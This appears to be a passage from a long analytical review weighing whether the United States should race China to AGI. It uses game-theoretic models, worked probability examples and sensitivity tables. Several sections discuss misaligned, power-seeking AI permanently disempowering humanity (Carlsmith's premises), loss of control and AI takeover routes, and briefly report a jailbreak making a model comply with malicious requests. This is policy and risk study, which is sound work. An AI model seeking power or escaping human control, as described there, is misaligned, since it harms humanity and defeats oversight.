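These thresholds can be converted into severities of lock-in. Losing the race safely is one point worse than winning, and a catastrophe is 1 + *C* points worse, so if *C* is 1.6, losing is about 38% as bad as a catastrophe. In the first row, two countries could keep to a mutual pause if each thought losing the race was less than 38% as bad as losing control of AI, and one would pause alone if it thought the figure was less than about 10%. Someone who gives a rival's victory a severity of 0.8 should expect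 both countries to race, while someone who gives it 0.2, as for the prosperous dictatorship described earlier, should expect a mutual pause to hold if the countries can agree on one.

A large lead changes the leader's choice more than the laggard's. If the lead is twice what the laggard could gain by racing, the leader's best choice is to pause whether or not the laggard races, and the leader still wins 82% of the time if the laggard races. The laggard races unless *C* is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this worry. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and people also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Governments have advisers and much more to lose than people in an experiment, but the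 result matches the desperation of the trailing side in the Stafford model.

Roussel and colleagues present their results as support for a moratorium, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. But in their model, a country that pauses can still win, so their "pause" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. The model is therefore a better argument for slowing down than for stopping.

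### Pacing when each side can watch the other

In the weeks after Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies could do it without government help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that care only about their profits and can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

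When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable, because a leader controls how far the frontier gets ahead of safety and would rather wait than risk its profits. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, as in RAND's coordination game.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year at full speed, and the safety threshold rises at half that speed. If they stay at the threshold, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk. Racing adds another 10 percentage points of growth, so pacing together is better for both if racing carries a constant risk of more than roughly 10% a year. A firm might still race when the risk is somewhat higher, because its profits grow even faster if it advances alone.

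Those are large risks to take for profit, and firms that also cared about the rest of humanity would slow down sooner. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but that racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their strongest models, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports putting outside evaluators inside companies. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, though a government may value a decisive advantage far more than a company values its profits.

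*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats detection between states in a similar way. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If inspectors find violations quickly, the first country to cheat has only about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows, but if they are slow, its chance could be much higher. For example, if winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20% chance of catastrophe, cheating has a higher expected value than keeping the agreement only when the chance of winning is above 62.5% (0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1). Fast detection can therefore make an agreement hold even if neither country trusts the other.

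### Racing for something not worth having

Companies might race even if they expect AGI to be bad for them. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. So a company's decision to race is poor evidence that it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. The model also suggests that mergers could sometimes make AI safer, though they would give fewer people control over it.

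A large lead can remove some of this pressure. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, combines the Armstrong model with an economic model in which using more AI makes people richer but more likely to die. In the combined model, winning matters less to people who are already rich, so both teams eventually prefer safety to more income.

In one of Currie's examples, the loser's consumption is 30% below the winner's. If the lead is large enough, the leader can choose the level of AI use that is best for everyone and still win. At half that lead, it uses about three and a half times as much AI to stay ahead, and the chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%. Even with the smaller lead, it would face no such pressure if losing did the follower little harm. Currie assumes that defeat is mild partly because Japan's income per person had reached about 77%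 of the American level by 1980. An authoritarian lock-in could be far harsher, and the leader would then need a much larger lead to be careful and still win.

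## Which probabilities decide the verdict

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their input values. The inequality that compares racing with an alternative has only a few inputs, so one can change each in turn and see which changes reverse the answer.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose racing cuts the chance that an authoritarian state reaches AGI first from 50% to 20%. Being first is decisive with probability 0.4. The winner then uses its advantage to dominate others with probability 0.6, and its rule lasts with probability 0.6. Racing therefore lowers the risk of a worldwide lock-in by

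> 30 percentage points × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.3 percentage points.

If lock-in is half as bad as loss of control, this benefit offsets an increase of 2.2 percentage points in the risk of loss of control. If racing raises that risk by more, it is the worse choice, even if it adds no risk of war.

Someone more worried about lock-in might use 0.8 for each of the last three probabilities. Racing then lowers the risk of lock-in by 15.4 points, and the break-even point rises to about 7.7.

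The starting figures overstate the benefit of racing. They assume that racing cuts China's chance of being first from 50% to 20%, which on the bell curve used earlier for the American lead means turning a tie into a five-month lead. The United States is probably ahead already, so racing would add less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that dropping the proposed safety rules would save American developers three to six days. If America already leads by seven months, gaining six days lowers the chance that China is first by about 0.7 percentage points. Dropping the rules would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of losing control by more than about 1 in 2,000.

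### Varying one input at a time

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. War has a severity of 0.2 on a scale where loss of control is 1. Few writers on the subject give probabilities, so most of the ranges are rough translations of their views into numbers.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of lock-in | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 5.6 points |
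| Chance that being first is decisive | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 4.9 points |
| Fall in the chance that the authoritarian state is first | 30 points | 5 to 53 points | 0.4 to 3.8 points |
| Chance that the winner's rule lasts | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 3.2 points |
| Chance that the winner dominates others | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 points |
| Chance of a power grab in a winning democracy | 0 | 0 to 35% | 2.2 to 0.9 points |
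| War risk that racing adds | 0 | −1 to 5 points | 2.4 to 1.2 points |

None of these break-even points is above 6 percentage points. Estimates of how much loss-of-control risk racing adds vary far more, from close to zero for people who think safety research speeds up along with capability, to about 15 points on niplav's personal estimates and probably much higher for Tegmark. This added risk therefore affects the verdict more than any other input, and no survey has measured it.

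The severity of lock-in ranges from a prosperous dictatorship to a dictatorship with a one-in-ten chance of extreme cruelty. Someone who counts all future generations equally might choose a severity of 0.95, which gives a break-even point of 4.1. Concern for the far future thus strengthens the case for racing in this example.

The chance that being first is decisive matters almost as much. The other large input is how much racing lowers the chance that the authoritarian state is first, and this depends heavily on the alternative to racing. The low estimate, 5 percentage points, assumes a seven-month American lead. The high estimate comes from niplav's simulation, in which the United States drops out if it doesn't race.

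War ranks last mainly because of its low severity. Racing would have to add about 11 points of war risk for war alone to cancel its benefit, or 4.3 points if a war were as bad as lock-in. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant, because of the commitment problem and because states have reasons to mislead each other about their strength and resolve. Someone persuaded by it might well put the risk above the table's 5 points.

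The risk of a domestic power grab can weaken the case for racing more than its place in the table suggests. If leaders in a winning democracy have a 35% chance of seizing power, the chance that an American victory ends in a worldwide lock-in is 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.6 = 8.4%, compared with 14.4% for an authoritarian victory. The benefit of racing then shrinks by more than half, and it would disappear if racing also raised the 35% to about 44%.

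In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to get it would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with it. So assuming a more powerful AGI doesn't always strengthen the case for racing.

### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

Racing could also lower the risk of losing control of AI if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

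Suppose a Chinese winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI and an American winner that doesn't race has a 10% chance. With the starting figures, racing could raise the American risk to 14.6% before it became the worse choice. If the Chinese risk were also 10%, the limit would be 12.7%.

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the DeepSeek result mostly measures how easily people can misuse a model, which is a poor guide to whether it would escape control. The worst publicly known loss of control over AI agents happened at OpenAI, though Chinese laboratories may have had unreported incidents.

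### What each position depends on

Few prominent writers on racing have published a calculation like this one. Their arguments still show which inputs they rely on.

| Position | What it depends on most | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Being first is very likely to be decisive, and the leader will use its lead for safety | Stated, without probabilities |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The United States can widen its lead without adding loss-of-control risk | Inferred from the policies it recommends |
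| Amodei, September 2026 | Extra time would greatly reduce the risk of losing control | Stated |
| Tegmark | Racing is overwhelmingly likely to end in loss of control | Stated |
| Fearon | Being first gives little power over nuclear-armed states | Stated; the probability of 0.05 is inferred |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | American restraint makes China less likely to race | Stated |

Aschenbrenner's view might correspond to a 0.9 chance that being first is decisive, 0.8 that the winner dominates others and 0.9 that its rule lasts. With the other starting figures, the break-even point is 9.7 points. He also expects a large lead to make AI development safer, so he may think racing adds little or no risk. Unless the leader would stop for safety work, his argument holds only if the added risk is below 9.7 points.

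Anthropic's case for chip controls rests on much weaker assumptions than the case for racing. A policy that adds no loss-of-control risk is worthwhile at any positive break-even point, unless it makes war more likely. Suppose chip controls changed the chance that China is first as much as racing does in the example. If there were a 0.4 chance that being first is decisive, the controls would be worthwhile unless they raised the risk of war by about 11 percentage points. If that chance were only 0.05, they would be worthwhile unless they raised it by about 1.4 points. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the case for racing more than the case for chip controls, since even a small benefit can justify a policy with small risks.

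Between May and September, the main change in Anthropic's public position was Amodei's growing fear of losing control of AI. He still wrote in September that a Chinese lead would allow China to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard complains that Amodei never shows how an AI lead becomes military domination, and calls the argument an "incomplete link chain". The argument is missing the probability that being first is decisive. This gap matters less for a proposal to slow down while keeping the lead than it would for a proposal to race, because slowing down carries less risk and so needs less justification.

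A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspects that the real disagreement is about which catastrophe is more likely. The commenter says Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, and guesses that he puts the chance of more or less permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes. The second figure is a guess about another person's beliefs, but it shows how likely lock-in would need to be for a very strong case for racing. If racing halved a 60% chance of lock-in, it would be worthwhile as long as it added less than 15 percentage points of loss-of-control risk.

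Tegmark's conclusion holds under almost any view of China. If an authoritarian winner were certain to dominate the world forever, racing would lower the risk of lock-in by the full 30 points, and the break-even point would be 15 points of added risk. Since Tegmark compares racing with a ban on AGI, he almost certainly thinks racing adds more risk than that. His argument could fail if developers learned to control AGI sooner than he expects, or if countries could not enforce the ban.

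Fearon's position implies a break-even point of about 0.3 points. But he writes that he has no considered view on AI that threatens security with "agency" of its own, so he supplies only one side of the comparison. His argument also mainly covers states with nuclear weapons, and he accepts that the first country to use AGI well in battle might seize territory from states without them. A winner might therefore dominate much of the world while leaving the other nuclear powers alone. Someone who counted that as lock-in would need a figure above 0.05.

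Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think much depends on how China responds. If American restraint led China to slow down too, China's chance of being first if America didn't race might be 30% instead of 50%. Racing would then lower that chance by only 10 points, and the break-even point would fall to 0.7. They also doubt that a small lead is decisive. If AI improves in many steps, a leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one. A decisive advantage also requires that someone still controls the AI, which becomes less likely when AI improves itself quickly. A fast race could therefore raise the risk of losing control and lower the value of winning.

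### Calling off an even race

The calculations above use average outcomes, but a government may also care about the size of the gamble. In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the closer the race, the stronger the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

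Their argument relies on risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. Suppose dominating the world is worth 100 to a country, keeping the present balance of power is worth 50, and being dominated is worth 0. A race with even odds is then worth 50 on average, the same as calling it off. But a risk-averse country might score each outcome by the square root of its value, which gives 10, 7.1 and 0. The race now averages 5, while calling it off scores 7.1, so the country should race only if its chance of winning is above 71%. If the race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, the country's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs must be above about 79%.

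The argument for stopping holds only if the rival will also stop. If one country holds back while the other races ahead, the result is disastrous for the country that held back. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that the two countries would own and run together, so that both would get the most powerful AI at the same time. Each would still worry that the other was secretly building something stronger.

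They also discuss races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. An AI that is 5% better than the rival's might make a country 5% more likely to win a war, while one that is 10% better might make it 20% more likely. The side already ahead therefore has the most to gain from pushing on. Two level competitors gain little, because each can match the other's investment. If an advantage in computing power compounds, as Anthropic claims, the race has momentum, and the United States has more reason to compete now than it would if China had caught up.

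A large lead is a poor reason to sprint. A runner half a mile from the finish could walk there in ten minutes, while even a world-class opponent with ten miles left would need more than 40. If sprinting carried a risk of a heart attack, the leader would be wiser to walk. The same logic favors an AI developer slowing down while staying ahead, although it can't see exactly how far back its rival is.

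Risk aversion can favour racing as well as restraint, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Someone who considers a cruel permanent dictatorship worse than extinction might race to prevent one.

### Decisions that can be revised

A government that slows down for six months can speed up again afterwards, but it can't undo a loss of control. This difference can make waiting the better choice even when racing looks better on present evidence.

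In the version of the example with a break-even point of 7.7, suppose racing adds either 1 point or 10 points of loss-of-control risk, with equal probability. The average is 5.5, so racing now gains 2.2 points. Suppose also that six months of research would show which figure was right, but the delay would reduce racing's benefit by a fifth, to 6.1 points. The government would then race only if the added risk was 1 point. It would gain 5.1 points half the time, or about 2.6 on average, which is more than it gains by racing immediately. Waiting stops being better if the delay reduces the benefit by more than about 30%.

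Waiting does little good if researchers learn nothing in the meantime, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Waiting also works only while the government can still switch to racing, because a country could not catch up once its rival had a decisive advantage.

The same reasoning applies to individual policies. If Washington refuses to sell China advanced chips this year, it can sell them next year, but it can't take back chips it has already delivered. Likewise, a company that keeps a model private can publish it later, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. In both cases, this is a reason for caution as long as better evidence is likely to arrive soon.

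### Evidence that would change the answer

The most valuable evidence would show how much safer extra time makes AI. If the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic train with slower reinforcement learning broke rules much less often than equally capable agents trained at full speed, that would suggest that racing adds a lot of risk. The comparison would be imperfect, because the companies changed their safeguards at the same time. Evaluators inside the companies could also record when testers found each serious fault. A shorter test would miss little if most faults turned up in the first two weeks, but it would be much more dangerous if many took months to find.

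The best evidence about the chance that being first is decisive would be military. Fearon's argument would be much weaker if navies began to find each other's missile submarines reliably. He also says that a country able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's military communications could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. An exercise could test part of the question by giving one side the newest models and the other side models six months older. Bauschard suggests asking whether an advantage works outside benchmarks, survives the other side's countermeasures, and outlasts the next model release.

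Security matters too, because a rival that can steal a model can erase a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would stop the most determined attacks by the best-resourced states. If a laboratory reached level 5, a lasting lead and a decisive advantage would both be more plausible.

Evidence about China's intentions would help show how much racing changes who is first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. Large state investment in frontier models or limits on researchers' travel would be signs that a race had begun. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private,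 but the laboratories may be doing so to make money.

Unlike the probabilities, the severity of lock-in depends largely on values. Researchers can study how dictatorships treat their people, but no observation can show how much freedom is worth compared with survival. If racing adds 3 percentage points of loss-of-control risk, it is the better choice at a severity of 1.3 and the worse one at 0.2, whatever researchers learn about the probabilities of lock-in.

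## What multiplying the premises does to the verdict

The worked example assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 to the three steps from being first to a lasting world dictatorship. None of these is tiny, but their product is only about 0.14. A writer can make a danger look unlikely by listing more steps that must all happen first, or likely by listing more separate ways it could happen. Both kinds of argument appear in the debate about racing.

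### Arguments that need every premise

The conclusion of a conjunctive argument depends on all of its premises being true. The probability that they are all true is at most that of the least likely premise, and it is lower unless the others are certain to be true whenever that one is. For example, if four independent premises are each 90% likely, the probability that all four are true is about 66%.

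Premises are often not independent, so the correct calculation makes each probability conditional on the premises before it:

> P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

In the case for racing, A could be that being first is decisive, B that the winner dominates others, and C that its rule lasts. Estimating C means imagining a world where a state has already used AI to subdue nuclear-armed rivals. AI that powerful would probably also be very good at surveillance, so the state's rule is more likely to last than the record of past dictatorships suggests.

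Ignoring such connections can cause a large error. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve explosively or gradually, and each of the three premises has a probability of 0.9 if it improves explosively and 0.3 if it improves gradually. Each premise then has an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.22. But the probability that all three are true is 0.73 in the explosive case and 0.03 in the gradual one, so the correct figure is the average of those two, 0.38.

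Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer. The first premise has a probability of 0.6. If it is true, explosive progress becomes more likely, which raises the probability of the second premise to 0.75 and the third to 0.84. The product, 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, is 0.38. With the other figures from the worked example, this correction raises the break-even point from 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points of added loss-of-control risk.

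Connections between premises can also make the conclusion less likely. A dictator's rule lasts only if the dictator controls the AI, and explosive progress may make control harder. Suppose explosive progress gives a 0.9 chance that being first is decisive but only a 0.3 chance that the winner's rule lasts, and gradual progress reverses the two figures. If both kinds of progress are equally likely, each premise has an average chance of 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 0.36. The true figure is 0.27.

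### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each a probability of 50%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this forecast to illustrate three mistakes:

- People use unconditional probabilities, or don't adjust them far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
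- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win, but one surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The market's figure is better evidence because it shows how much the later probabilities should have risen once Trump had passed the earlier stages.

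The case for racing is vulnerable to the same mistakes. The worked example gives a 0.6 chance that a world dictatorship lasts. A sceptic could split this into three stages: the regime survives the ruler's death, avoids coups and keeps control of its AI. A cautious reader might give each stage a 0.7 chance, which lowers the combined chance to 0.34. The break-even point then falls from 2.2 to 1.2, even though the reader has learned nothing new about dictatorships.

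The example Yudkowsky considered worst was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that there was only one plausible route to revival. He admits that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and adjust fully for all of them. But he argues that breaking a forecast into stages forces people to think about each one, which helps them avoid excessive optimism about plans. Businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many visitors to a website will click, sign up and pay.

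A business can check each of those estimates against thousands of customers, but nobody has data on dictatorships run by AI. Splitting the lock-in argument into stages still helps show where people disagree. The probability we get by multiplying the stages deserves much less trust than a sales forecast, and it should change little when someone splits the same argument differently.

### Carlsmith's six premises

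The case against racing also depends on a chain of premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises. Nate Soares, a much more pessimistic researcher, assigned his own probabilities to them in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

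| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
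| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 1% with optimistic inputs and about 40% with pessimistic ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also treats the product as a lower bound, since AI could take over in ways that don't fit all six premises.

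Soares thinks that Carlsmith's method lowered his estimate. A person trying to look reasonably uncertain might give every premise about 50%, which produces 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Soares himself got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from the longer one. He also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Someone might assume that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance. A reviewer called Eli similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

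Carlsmith answers that some arguments really are conjunctive. For example, a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning on New Year's Day while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability. Using fewer premises can hide how much has to go right or wrong. His own three-premise version also gives about 5%, so the number of premises doesn't explain most of his disagreement with Soares. Survival also probably doesn't require all three of Soares's conditions, because a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

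If a hidden cause links several premises, Carlsmith recommends making it a premise of its own. In the Trump example, the cause might be his unusual skill as a campaigner, and in the AI case it might be very fast progress or incompetent governments. Carlsmith doubts that one cause links all the premises, because the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond.

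A sceptic who discounts long chains of premises should therefore discount both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith's first premise, that such AI becomes feasible, has to be left out because the lock-in calculation already assumes that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five premises gives a 7.9% risk of losing control. If racing makes hurried developers more willing to use dangerous systems, and so raises the probability of his fourth premise from 65% to 80%, the risk rises by 1.8 percentage points to 9.7%.

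The table compares this cost with the benefit of racing in the worked example. The discount multiplies each premise by 0.8.

| | Benefit, as the added loss-of-control risk it offsets | Added loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Discount on the three lock-in premises | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Discount on the premises of both arguments | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |

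Racing is slightly better at first, worse when the sceptic discounts only the lock-in argument, and better again when the sceptic discounts both arguments. The last result isn't reliable either, because it favours racing on the basis that Carlsmith used five premises and the lock-in calculation uses three, and either number could have been different. A sceptic would do better to correct particular premises for particular reasons than to discount every premise by the same amount.

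### Many risks and many routes

Opponents of racing also use an argument with the opposite structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it the "many risks argument", and it lists five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
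- A country starts a preventive war.
- AI causes one disruption after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told, until humans no longer control the whole.

Any one of these would be enough. If each of the five has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving the technical problem of alignment would directly remove only the first danger on the list, and that several could occur long after the race ended. A country that won the race and kept control of its AI could therefore still suffer a catastrophe.

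They describe the risks as independent because someone who rejects one of the five has little reason to reject the others, but they acknowledge in a footnote that all five assume large advances in AI. This shared assumption matters less than one might expect. If each risk were 10% in a world of fast progress and zero in a world of slow progress, and the two worlds were equally likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 20%. It would fall to 5% only if the five always happened together. The footnote also mentions that one risk can fall as another rises. If AI turns out to be easy to control, misaligned AI is less of a danger, but people who want to misuse AI have a more reliable tool.

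A larger problem is that 23% is the total risk, including the risk that would exist without racing. Suppose each of the five risks is 4% without racing and 5% with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from 18.5% to 22.6%, so racing adds about four points. That is still more than the benefit in the worked example if all the catastrophes are as bad as loss of control. But a war that humanity could recover from should count less than a permanent loss of power.

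The list also includes malevolent misuse, such as a dictator using AGI to dominate the world, which is the danger racing is supposed to reduce. Racing lowers this risk from foreign dictators, but raises it at home if a faster, more secretive American project lets someone seize power. It is therefore a mistake to count the whole risk of misuse against racing.

A long list of dangers can also make the total risk look too high. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD points out that small overestimates add up when any one of many events is enough to cause harm. If the five risks were really 2% each, the chance of at least one would be under 10%, and a reader who overestimated each at 5% would more than double it. Few people do this calculation explicitly. More often they call the case for a danger "disjunctive", meaning that there are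 many routes to it, and leave the reader to assume that the total must be large.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it and another 6% chance from everything else that AGI could cause or make worse. By these estimates, an opponent of racing who considers only misaligned AI leaves out half of the risk, although some of that half may be authoritarian lock-in.

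Lock-in can also happen by several routes. An authoritarian state might conquer its rivals with a decisive advantage, or slowly make other countries dependent on its technology without having one. A dictatorship might also emerge from a great-power war, or from a coup in the democracy that won the race. The worked example covers only the first route, so it probably understates the total risk of lock-in. But a defender of racing can't simply assume that racing reduces the other risks as well, because it may make a war or a domestic coup more likely. If racing cuts the risk from foreign conquest from 4% to 2% and from foreign dependence from 3% to 2.5%, but raises the risks from war and from coups by one percentage point each, it lowers the total by only half a point.

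### Assumptions that make a race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two sides share their most important premises, so neither can simply reject the other's. Their argument about superintelligence starts from two assumptions held by people who want to race: the first state to build it gets a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They say there would be no reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways.

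The most immediate danger is preventive war, perhaps beginning with a limited strike that the attacker hopes won't lead to nuclear retaliation. Stopping espionage could make an attack more likely, since a rival that can steal the technology has less need to destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then, they argue, nobody needs to race against it. The leader might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it can win, but only in a close race that leaves no time for safety.

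The first exception is wider than they suggest, because a country might race against a rival that isn't yet racing if it expects the rival to start later. A fourth possibility is that the rival sees the danger but is still afraid to attack a nuclear power. They answer that it might gamble on a limited war, but that is weaker evidence than showing it would be irrational not to.

The next danger is loss of control, which would be terrible with an AI that can defeat a superpower's army. A decisive advantage also suggests that AI improves very suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Sudden improvement leaves a smaller safety margin. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that a leader might pull ahead gradually instead, but calls this less likely because rivals would see the result coming and the technology would spread.

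The last danger is a seizure of power at home, because an AI able to dominate foreign armies could also dominate the country that built it.

Success in the race therefore also depends on three conditions all being met. The winner has to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy. If the chances were 90%, 85% and 80%, each assuming the earlier conditions were met, the chance of complete success would be about 61%.

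Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, the same kind of coordination game as in the RAND model. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because they assume that racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

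Another of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. In the example, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate America. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will accept the 10% risk. If the 20% were entirely the chance of Chinese domination, and Washington considered that less than half as bad as losing control, it would hold back.

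### How belief in a decisive advantage changes the answer

The table shows what has to be true for each catastrophe. War is different from the others because it depends on what leaders believe.

| | Foreign lock-in by conquest | Loss of control | Preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Must be true | Must be true | Leaders must believe it |
| Being first is decisive | Must be true | Need not be true | Leaders must fear it |
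| The winner controls its AI | Must be true | Must be false | Leaders must fear it |

Someone who stops believing that being first is decisive should expect less benefit from racing, and fewer preventive wars if leaders come to share their doubts. But they have much less reason to stop worrying about misaligned AI because, as Mateusz points out, an AI might be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably reshaping world politics in one country's favour. Some danger of war would remain too. If neither side could win decisively, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, in which proxy wars might escalate into a direct one.

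Stronger belief in a decisive advantage raises the benefit of racing and both of its main risks. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument can't establish whether the benefit rises faster than the risks. The next table takes the benefit from the worked example. It assumes that racing adds one point of loss-of-control risk if being first is never decisive and three points if it always is, with a steady rise in between. It also assumes that the added war risk rises from zero to five points over the same range, and that a war is a fifth as bad as loss of control. All figures in the table are in points of loss-of-control risk or their equivalent.

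| Chance that being first is decisive | Benefit from less lock-in | Cost from loss of control | Cost from war | Net effect of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | +1.2 |

With these numbers, greater belief in a decisive advantage favours racing, even though such an advantage makes the race more dangerous. But if sudden progress made AI so much harder to control that the added loss-of-control risk rose from one point to more than 4.4, rather than to three, racing would be the worse choice in every row of the table, and even if being first were certain to be decisive. Both sides can therefore accept that a decisive advantage makes racing dangerous and still disagree about whether to race.

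### Fear of China and confidence in alignment

People who fear China most tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, while people who fear an AI race tend to play down the authoritarian threat. *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad*, a post whose author worries about both, calls this pattern a mistake. The hostility of foreign governments is no evidence about the danger of hurried AI development, or vice versa. The author opposes racing on present evidence but thinks that in some possible worlds there would be no alternative.

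Some of the pattern may come from self-interest or wishful thinking. The post notes that leaders of AI companies may have "less patriotic reasons" for wanting to race. People are also more comfortable believing that the policy they prefer has few downsides.

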